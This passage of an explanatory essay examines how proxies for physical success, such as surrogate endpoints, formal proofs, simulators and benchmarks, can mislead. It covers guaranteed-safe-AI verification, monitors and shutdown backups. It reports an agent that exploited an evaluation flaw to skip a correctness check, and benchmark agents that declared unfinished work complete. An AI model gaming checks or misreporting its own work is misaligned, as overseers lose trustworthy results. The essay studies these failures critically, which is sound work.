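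EDF and the regulator then had to make a new forecast. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* reports that in February 2022 EDF presented data suggesting that the cracks grew through only a limited part of the pipe wall, and that the regulator asked for deeper analysis. One physical reason to expect such a limit is that welding leaves some of the metal in compression, which can stop a crack about a quarter of the way through. But early in 2023, inspectors found a crack 23 mm deep at another plant, Penly. According to Simon, the affected pipes are 20 to 25 mm thick, and a crack could threaten them at a depth of around 5 to 7 mm.

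Workers had ground out and rewelded that joint during construction, and some repairs of this kind remove the helpful compression. By February 2024, EDF had carried out 972 weld inspections and found 54 cracks deeper than 2 mm. Every stress corrosion crack of 6 mm or more was in a repaired weld. The forecast of limited growth had held for ordinary welds but not for some repaired ones. Inspectors couldn't see a weld's repair history from the outside.

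The inspection programme that followed allowed for the possibility that engineers were still wrong. It covered every repaired weld in the affected systems and a larger sample of the pipes engineers considered susceptible. It also included a minimum sample of pipes they thought were safe, to test their understanding. If inspectors look only where current theory predicts damage, they are unlikely to discover that the theory is incomplete.

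Replacing pipes hasn't ended stress corrosion. Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n'est plus un problème selon l'ASNR* reports that in October 2025 inspectors found a crack 2.8 mm deep in a section that EDF had replaced only at the end of 2021. In January 2026 the head of ASNR, the regulator that succeeded ASN, said that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants. Its exact cause remains poorly understood, but EDF wants to manage it with long-term monitoring and suitable maintenance, which can work without a full explanation if inspectors find the damage in time.

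### When a well-founded proxy misleads

Researchers can test proxies more rigorously in medicine than at Civaux, because they can compare thousands of patients and count deaths. A proxy in a medical trial is called a surrogate endpoint. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes.

Irregular heartbeats once looked like a good surrogate for death after a heart attack. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) describe extra beats from the heart's lower chambers as a known risk factor for such deaths. Doctors often used drugs to suppress the beats, and it seemed reasonable that this would save lives.

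The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. It began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, with plans to randomise 4,400 heart attack survivors. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, according to a copy of the trial record from Veeva. Only patients who responded went on to the main trial, where they received either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats they had not suppressed.

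The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because more people were dying on them. In the final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, the patients had been in the trial for an average of 10 months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, causing roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but the researchers stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

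The surrogate was based on two true facts, that patients with more extra beats were more likely to die and that the drugs suppressed the beats. But extra beats can be a sign of a damaged heart without causing death, and a drug can affect survival in other ways. The usual explanation is that these drugs slow electrical signals through the heart, which can set off a more dangerous rhythm in scarred muscle. Anyone who tracked only the extra beats would have counted the treatment as a success.

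In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received shouldn't help them predict the outcome. The surrogate in CAST failed this condition, because the drugs improved it but worsened survival.

Researchers can rarely prove that a surrogate meets Prentice's condition, so they also compare results across many trials to see whether treatments that change the surrogate more also change the outcome more. Blood pressure does well on this test, since several kinds of drug that lower it in different ways also prevent strokes. The evidence is strongest for a new drug that works similarly to those already tested.

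For serious diseases, American regulators can accept a less certain surrogate under a scheme called accelerated approval. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company normally has to run further trials to confirm that benefit. If the trials fail, regulators can withdraw the approval. Patients get the drug sooner, but some take it before anyone knows whether it helps.

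The same distinction matters for the footbridge. Engineers might find that existing bridges that sag less in the opening-day load test also last longer. A designer could then reduce the sag by welding extra plates under the deck. Each weld would be a new place for fatigue cracks to start, so the bridge could do better in the load test and still fail sooner. To find out whether the plates make the bridge last longer, engineers would need evidence from bridges stiffened this way, not just from bridges that were stiff for other reasons.

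## Can a formal proof cover a physical outcome?

A formal proof can cover a physical outcome only when it is combined with claims about the world that people have to support in other ways. Engineers might prove, for example, that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength and the crowds on it stay below a certain weight. They can't prove that the steel in the finished bridge has that strength, or that crowds will stay below that weight for 50 years. The proof's value therefore depends on how good the evidence for these claims is, and on what happens if one of them is false.

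### Facts about the world

In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who studied how to write requirements for software, put this dependence into a formula. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes it as

E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, the condition the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine and covers only what the machine does at its points of contact with the world, such as reading a sensor or switching on a motor. E is a list of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, with no further knowledge of the world. A town would call R success, so S in this formula is narrower than a success specification.

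Jackson's main example is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor in the shaft, so it can't observe the car's position directly. Jackson therefore includes two facts in E: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake let the car travel 10 inches, the car would stop 1.75 inches above the floor, even though the computer had done exactly what S requires.

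E also involves a forecast. Jackson points out that it has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is working, and that installing a machine can change people's behaviour in ways that are very hard to predict. Zave later summarised their joint work by writing that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

### A relief valve

Suppose the town has a boiler that feeds steam into a tank. An electronic controller reads a pressure sensor and can open a relief valve. The requirement R is that the pressure in the tank never exceeds 12 bar. The specification S is that whenever the sensor reads 10 bar or more, the controller signals the valve to open within 0.2 seconds.

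R doesn't follow from S alone, because S doesn't mention the actual pressure. The engineers have to add four facts about the environment:

- The sensor is accurate to within 0.3 bar.
- The valve opens fully within 0.5 seconds of the signal.
- The pressure rises by no more than 1 bar per second.
- Once open, the valve lets steam out at least as fast as the boiler makes it.

The proof is then short. By the time the true pressure reaches 10.3 bar, the sensor must read at least 10 bar. The valve is fully open within another 0.7 seconds, and the pressure rises by at most 0.7 bar in that time, so it never passes 11 bar. A proof assistant such as Lean could check this argument, and programmers could also prove that the controller's software meets S.

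None of this provides evidence for the four facts. Engineers can compare the sensor with a better gauge and time the valve on a test bench, but a valve that opens in 0.5 seconds today may stick after ten winters. If it does, the tank can burst even though the controller works perfectly. Someone might also fit a larger burner that raises the pressure by 4 bar per second. The pressure could then reach 10.3 + 0.7 × 4 = 13.1 bar before the valve was fully open.

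The engineers could try to prove one of the facts from more basic ones. For example, they might derive the opening time of 0.5 seconds from a model of the valve's spring and seal, but they would then need to know how much friction the seal will have after ten winters. Starting from the laws of physics wouldn't help either, because the laws don't determine what condition a particular valve is in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point about toxic molecules. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

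People can easily mistake a fact about the machine for a fact about the world. In 1979, part of the reactor core at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted after a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

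### Fetzer's objection

The controller is a physical object too, and in 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that programmers had not really proved anything about such objects. In *Program verification*, he wrote that people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer causes physical events, and no deduction can guarantee how those events will turn out. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

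Attackers have since exploited this gap to break formally verified systems by tampering with the physical behaviour of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues mention. In one kind of memory chip, for instance, rapidly reading the same row of cells many thousands of times can flip bits in the row next to it. A proof about the program assumes that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them, so it doesn't apply when bits flip this way.

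Fetzer's article caused a long dispute, and some computer scientists complained that their field had discussed the issue for years. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that Fetzer's point applies to all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is informative about a physical thing if the model fits it closely enough. People can have good reasons to believe that it does, though they can't prove it, as when an engineer uses geometry to measure a field.

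Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, takes a similar view. People who verify the design of a secure system typically assume that nobody can break its encryption. They need to address every such assumption, but not necessarily with another proof.

Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee what a machine will do, but his objection matters much less for the controller's chip than for the valve. As Jackson notes, engineers have built computers so carefully that, for practical purposes, a programmer can rely on the formal description in the manual. Nobody has a description that reliable for a ten-year-old valve, let alone for a crowd or a river.

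### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, sets out a plan for using proofs of this kind to make powerful AI systems safe. The plan's three components correspond closely to the formula. The world model is E, the safety specification is R, and the verifier checks that R follows from the world model and the AI system's behaviour.

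Suppose an AI system takes over the town's boiler to save fuel. Its developers would start with the world model, which has to describe what will happen to the tank after any command the AI might give. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for this model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Near the bottom is a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Further up are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, and above those are models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, developers need no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "The controller never sends the signals to open and close at the same time" is one such specification, but it doesn't rule out a burst tank.

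The developers would then write the safety specification. It is easy to express "the pressure stays below 12 bar" in symbols, but hard to express "the boiler never harms anyone", because people disagree about what counts as harm and whether anyone is harmed depends on far more than the boiler. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues also regard this as a serious difficulty, but they think AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

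Finally, the verifier produces a guarantee. Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, describes several kinds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For the tank, they would look like this:

| Kind of guarantee | What it establishes, relative to the world model |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no proof | The pressure never exceeds 12 bar |
| Proven bound | The probability of exceeding 12 bar within a year is at most 1 in 100,000 |
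| Proof of convergence | If the computer ran for long enough, its estimate would settle on a correct bound |

A proof of convergence is weaker than a proven bound because the computer always stops eventually and may do so before finding a rare way for the tank to burst. The proof is more useful if the developers can also calculate how many possibilities the computer has left to examine.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue that AI developers should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding then brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They cite David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge for the first figure and a 2014 dissertation by Wesley Cook for the second.

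The comparison is loose. The older figure is for new bridges in their first few years, whereas the newer one is for bridges of all ages, most of which had already survived their early years. Steel also replaced iron over this period, and regular inspections became normal, so theory doesn't explain all of the improvement. The engineers who used that theory relied on better models, safety margins and more experience of failure, not on proofs about outcomes. Even the modern failure rate is much higher than engineers calculate. A rate of 0.4% per decade adds up to about 2% over 50 years, nearly 300 times the notional Eurocode target of 7 in 100,000. Much of this gap may come from floods, collisions and old designs, which a proof about a new bridge under ordinary loads wouldn't cover.

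### Approximate models and short periods

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that developers will not obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He thinks they will at best prove things about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they had not proved that it would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop its computer.

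A formula in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows why the length of the period matters. Suppose that the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If someone proves that the specification holds in the model for n steps, then the probability that it holds in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day, this comes to 99.7% for a month but only about 16% for 50 years. The real probability could be much higher, because a bridge can survive many errors in the model, but the proof wouldn't give the town any reason to think so.

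Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model. Her main answer is that a model can be true without being exact. If a model's only claim about a temperature is that it will stay below 50 degrees, the claim is true whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything the real system can do and usually for some things it can't. The claim that the tank's pressure rises by no more than 1 bar per second works the same way, so the engineers don't need to know how fast the pressure will rise on a given day.

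If the engineers allowed for a rise of 4 bar per second, the valve would have to open at a reading of 8.9 bar instead of 10, and the town would waste steam on days when the tank was in no danger. The engineers would also still need evidence that the pressure can't rise faster than that.

Ammann's second answer is to monitor the system while it runs. A monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows, and if the two disagree, a simpler and more conservative controller takes over. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents keep measuring how well their models fit the environment. He observes that many current methods for verifying a system as it learns require an accurate model from the start. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe,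 but the robot has rarely been there and the model doesn't include the forklifts that use the shortcut. The verifier should then mark the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research proposal, and nobody has yet built the full system.

She also argues that guarantees for short periods can achieve a lot. An operator could approve an AI system for a fixed period and shut it down at the end unless someone verifies it again. Another method is to pair the AI system with a backup that can take over before a failure. Suppose the town's backup controller only turns off the burner, which stops the pressure from rising within 2 seconds. If the pressure never rises by more than 1 bar per second, the backup can keep the tank below 12 bar as long as it takes over by 10 bar. The AI system acts once a second, so the verifier lets it act only when the pressure is 9 bar or less. Each proof covers only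 one second of the AI system's operation, but repeating the check protects the tank for as long as the boiler runs.

This is a good answer for boilers, power grids and aircraft. It is less helpful for a footbridge, which can't switch to a backup structure when a member starts to fail. The nearest equivalent is closing the bridge, which works only if there are signs of damage before a collapse. Even for the boiler, the limit of 1 bar per second and the 2-second shutdown have to remain true for years. The operator still has to forecast how a burner and a fuel valve will behave, but that forecast is far easier to test than one of everything the AI system will do.

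A proof that a design is safe also leaves the AI system free to choose among safe designs. Ammann discusses the worry that a very capable system could hide something harmful in a solution that passes the verifier. If the developers can also prove that the solution is the only correct one, the system can only give the answer or withhold it. A footbridge has countless acceptable designs, so the developers would have to use Ammann's weaker version, which limits how much information the choice can carry. If they let the system pick from eight approved designs, its choice would carry at most three bits.

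### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing program, says he likes formal verification but thinks people claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the guaranteed safe AI framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to work directly on what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

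Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that the system meets it.

Both sides are partly right about the relief valve. The valve would need to open in time whether or not anyone wrote a proof, so the proof didn't create this difficulty. Writing the proof does force the engineers to list the facts they rely on, and whoever orders a larger burner can then see that it breaks the limit of 1 bar per second. But the list contains only the facts needed to derive R, which is about pressure, so it doesn't include the strength of the tank. If rust has weakened the tank so that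 it bursts at 9 bar, every fact on the list can still be true and the proof valid. The engineers would be more likely to notice this by asking what could make a tank burst, as Hatfield-Dodds recommends, than by rechecking the proof.

The two sides disagree more sharply about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, had earlier proposed requiring a proof of safety for each sequence that a DNA-making machine produces. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson similarly objects that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating an entire body. Ammann replies that answering a narrower, more cautious question would be enough. Developers could model whether any protein that a virus makes can help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so. She admits that this rule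 would also block some useful gene therapies and that the work is too hard for current methods. The rule also covers only one route to harm, so others, such as toxins, would need separate rules.

Omohundro gave a different answer to Dickson. He says engineers can design systems from the beginning so that verification is feasible, so they don't need a method that can verify every possible program, which critics often point out is impossible. He also thinks that engineering disciplines already have formal models and rules for safe design, and that AI systems will soon make proofs much easier to produce.

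The relief valve example partly supports his view. An engineer can choose a valve with few moving parts and a sensor with a known maximum error, which makes the facts in E simpler and easier to test. The engineer can't redesign the weather, the passengers in a lift or the human body. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that programmers could prove that a machine never runs two motors in opposite directions, but to prove that it will never cause damage anywhere else, they would first need a list of everything that might be damaged.

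Young suggests relying on physical limits that hold whatever the software does. Many tanks already have one in the form of a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure overcomes it. Neither a bug nor a clever AI system can stop the valve from opening through software. The spring can still rust, so safety now depends on a claim about the metal instead of the software, but engineers know how to inspect metal.

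### Proving that aircraft will miss each other

Some of the best-known proofs about moving machines are for ACAS X, a system that America's aviation regulator developed to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend, not climb or not descend. Its developers used a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters to calculate the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table.

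In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues worked out when advice to a pilot is certain to keep two aircraft apart. They defined a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assumed that the aircraft approach each other in a straight line at a constant speed, that the other aircraft doesn't change its rate of climb, and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a certain acceleration. They also studied a version in which the pilot reacts after a delay.

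In an invented example of this calculation, two aircraft at the same height fly straight at each other, closing at 1,000 feet per second. The system tells one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once, accelerating at a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. If the aircraft start 20,500 feet apart, the pilot has 20 seconds before they are within 500 feet horizontally and gains about 460 feet of height, so the advice is safe. If they start 5,500 feet apart, the pilot has only 5 seconds and gains about 86 feet, so following the advice leads to a near collision.

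Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas for the safe situations and proved them correct with KeYmaera, a proof program for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers every combination of distance, height and speed that fits the assumptions. Simulated flights could not cover them all, because there are infinitely many.

They then compared their formulas with the advice given by the then-current version of ACAS X and found situations in which the advice conflicted with the theorem. In these situations, the aircraft could come too close even if the other aircraft held its course and the pilot obeyed. Such a conflict doesn't always mean that the system would fail, because ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later. Their later work therefore also identified the situations in which the initial advice leaves enough time for a correction. The proof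 was valuable partly because its mismatches with the real system showed the developers where to look.

The theorem doesn't apply if one of its assumptions is false. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an older collision-avoidance system told the crew of one aircraft to climb and the crew of another to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller, who had told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided. A correct proof that assumed pilots follow the system's instructions would not have covered this case.

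Researchers have also proved properties of a version of the system for drones, which uses 45 small neural networks instead of the table to save memory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that certain readings always lead a network to give certain advice. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small modern language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for useful verification. The drone proofs also covered only which outputs follow from which inputs, so the researchers would have had to add a model of how the drones fly to conclude anything about collisions.

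### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to make formal models and proofs take much less work to produce, through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Each system would work through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs. ARIA hoped this demonstration would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such checks.

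In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems for the programme, and moved the £18 million set aside for this to the programme's software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA also widened the purpose of the tools from controlling physical systems to checking software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents.

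Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He preferred applications of this kind because AI might change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme needed results sooner, and because people learn faster from experiments with information technology. He also wanted tools to help people oversee long research projects carried out by AI systems.

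Ammann, by then the programme's director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann names cybersecurity as the initial focus because the need is urgent and the potential for progress unusually strong. ARIA does not cite any failure to verify a physical system as a reason for the change. As the tools improve, it still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, including controllers that have a monitor and a backup.

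An earlier American military programme, HACMS, had shown that the approach could work on real machines. According to Ammann, its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. This is strong evidence that formal verification can help keep intruders out of a helicopter's computers, but not that anyone can prove the helicopter will stay in the air, which also depends on its rotor blades and the weather.

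Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". As with theorems in Lean, people can skip the proof but still have to read the statement. For a physical outcome, they also have to check the facts in the world model. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

For the town's tank, an AI system could write a proof of several thousand lines that no engineer reads. The engineer would spend the time on the four facts and the limit of 12 bar. A good tool might describe a case in which all four facts are true and the tank still bursts, for example because its walls are badly rusted. The engineer would then have to measure the walls.

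## What happens when AI optimises a proxy for physical success?

An AI system that searches for the design with the best score can find better designs, but the one it picks will tend to work less well than its score predicts. The score is an imperfect proxy, so a design can come top because it is good or because an error in the score favours it. These errors matter more as the system compares more designs.

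### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 designs for the footbridge, and in every one the critical member has a true mean resistance of 270 kN. That is too weak, since the member would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing over 50 years. A simulation estimates each member's resistance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 kN. The estimates are right on average, but the system picks the design with the highest estimate.

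| Designs compared | Average error of the winner, in standard deviations | Resistance the winner appears to have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 270 kN |
| 10 | 1.5 | 285 kN |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 302 kN |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 319 kN |

The member needs about 298 kN to meet the Eurocode target. All the designs are equally weak, so the winner should fall short. It usually will if there are 10 designs, but if there are 1,000 it will usually appear to pass.

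Smith and Winkler (2006) call this effect the optimiser's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. With only three options of equal value, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the paper's other figures because of an error in their simulation, but the general result stood.

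Real designs differ in quality, so the search also finds better ones. If the true resistances have a mean of 270 kN and a standard deviation of 10 kN, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs will appear to have a resistance of about 316 kN but really have about 293 kN. The search gains 23 kN over choosing at random, and the score overstates the chosen design's resistance by 23 kN.

Engineers can correct for the exaggeration by moving each score towards the average:

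corrected estimate = average + w × (score − average)

where w is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Here both variances are 100, so w is one half and the winner's 316 kN becomes 293 kN. Statisticians do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the individual values and the spread between them together. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it and that the blogger's own paper did so a year later.

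A more accurate simulation helps too. If the standard deviation of the error fell to 5 kN, the winner's true value would be about 299 kN and its score would be only 7 kN too high. Comparing fewer designs also reduces the overestimate, but it misses some good ones.

### When search finds a bug

The calculation above assumes well-behaved random errors, but a bug in the simulator can do more damage. Suppose 1 design in 1,000 triggers a bug that makes the member appear to have a resistance of 400 kN. A search of 10 designs has a 1% chance of including such a design, while a search of 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. The larger search will almost always pick a design that triggers the bug. On average, that design will be no stronger than one chosen at random, and so weaker than the member of about 281 kN that the smaller search would usually have found.

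An AI system that learns from its scores can reach that point much sooner, because after one design triggers the bug, it will propose more like it. If developers train the system against the simulator, it can also keep proposing such designs for later bridges.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects many examples from simulated evolution, in which a program makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that score best. In one example, Robert Feldt was working in the 1990s on a system to stop landing aircraft without putting too much force on them. The program found solutions with forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded a gentle landing, but the force would have been catastrophic on a real runway.

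In another case, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swim. His simulator calculated movement in short time steps using Euler's method, which treats speed as constant within each step. This works well for ordinary motion, but the errors build up when motion is very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors gave them free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

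To save computing time, a simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Simulated evolution then produced small creatures whose bodies sank into the ground between steps, and they moved by using the push the simulator gave them to get them out. The researchers discovered the flaw because the result looked absurd, but a less obvious error, such as a bridge member that is 10% too thin, could be missed because it looks normal.

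Language-model agents find the same kind of flaw. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that rewrites programs to run faster on graphics chips, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Anyone with the right chip could time the programs, so within days outside users found that one was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct results in some cases.

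Many designers also use learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on past examples rather than programs that solve physical equations. They are fast but tend to be least reliable for designs unlike those examples, and a search for extreme scores leads towards such designs. For example, protein designers at the University of Washington searched for sequences that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, predicted with high confidence would fold into a chosen shape. When they made the proteins in bacteria, most did not dissolve, and the median soluble yield was about 9 mg per litre of culture. In 2022 they kept the shapes but generated new sequences with a separately trained network, ProteinMPNN. The median yield rose to about 247 mg, and 73 of the 96 new proteins dissolved. The shapes had been reasonable, but the search had fitted the original sequences to AlphaFold's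 errors.

### Engineering tests for language models

Several benchmarks ask language models for engineering designs and score the results by simulation. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, which has 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and analogue chips. In one task, a model has to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Because many designs would work, a program extracts the design from the answer and simulates it instead of comparing it with a reference solution. The design passes only if it meets every requirement, but it also receives a score out of 100 that gives partial credit.

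OpenAI's o3 did best, with a pass rate of 34.4% over three attempts at each task. On the 13 structural tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 50%, and no model passed any of the analogue chip tasks. The models were also inconsistent. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once, it passed only 61% all three times. In the failures that Guo and colleagues examined by hand, the models mostly lacked engineering knowledge or broke a constraint stated in the task, and arithmetic was rarely the problem.

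When the models could see their results and try again, o3's pass rate on a subset of 71 tasks rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. This is a realistic way to work, since engineers also revise designs after simulating them. But the models revised their designs using the same evaluation that determined whether they passed, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test. Measuring how much would require an evaluation that the models had not used for their revisions.

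These models are now old. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from autumn 2026, tests agents that operate 26 professional engineering programs. Seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted a sample of 306 of its 1,301 tasks. A checking program reopens the files that an agent submits and measures properties such as dimensions, electrical connections and simulated quantities. For most tasks, the agent must satisfy every criterion. In optimisation tasks, such as reducing the mass of a part, a design that breaks any constraint scores zero, and other designs are scored on quality.

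The best model scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required passing work between several programs, only 3.6% of runs succeeded. Most failed runs either hit the limit on the number of turns or ended with the agent declaring the job finished even though its files did not pass. An engineer who relied on the agent's own report would have accepted many of those files. The two benchmarks' scores aren't comparable, because operating the software is a large part of the newer one.

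Other recent benchmarks test at what point a plausible design stops working. *CADEngBench* (2026) applies increasingly demanding checks to computer-aided design (CAD) models. For a steel bracket, the evaluator would first check that the program that draws it runs, that the shape is a valid solid with the required holes, and that the holes stay in place when someone changes the width. If the design passed, the evaluator would simulate a load using finite element analysis, which divides the bracket into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to 50 design briefs. *SimuVerity* (2026) simulates 101 models of engineering systems that agents build in Simulink, a widely used modelling program.

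A pass on any of these tests shows that a design meets a model-based criterion under the listed conditions. It doesn't show that a workshop could weld the joint properly, that the ground would hold or that the steel would survive 50 winters. The structural tasks in EngDesign are also limited to idealised two-dimensional shapes, such as simple trusses and rectangular beams, according to *VFEAgent* (2026). A real footbridge can twist, or sway sideways as the Millennium Bridge did.

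### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

Even when a laboratory experiment produces a real substance instead of a simulation, someone still has to work out what the substance is. In November 2023 a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders to make new compounds. The team originally claimed 41 new inorganic compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024).

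The lab took its targets from databases of compounds predicted by calculation to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published research proposed up to five initial recipes for each target (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). A robot then ground the product into powder and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged.

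Two machine-learning models estimated which compounds were in the powder and in what proportions. A program then checked their answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated diffraction pattern matches the measured one. If the target seemed to make up more than half the powder, the lab counted the attempt as a success. Otherwise it tried other recipes until one met that threshold or it ran out of recipes.

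The X-ray analysis was therefore a proxy that also controlled the search. Under such a rule, each failed recipe is another chance for a false success. The A-Lab tested about six recipes per target on average. If a check wrongly reported success for 5% of failed recipes, six failed recipes for the same target would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false success. However, the A-Lab's critics mainly found systematic errors.

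Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, including two that people had helped to make. In 35 of them, they found at least one of these errors:

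| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were arranged as predicted, and a known compound had the same atoms in a disordered arrangement | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error involves disordered crystals, in which two kinds of atom share the same positions at random, rather than each kind having its own as in an ordered crystal. The usual calculations can't handle shared positions, so the database of predictions contained only ordered structures. A known disordered compound could therefore appear in the database as a new ordered one.

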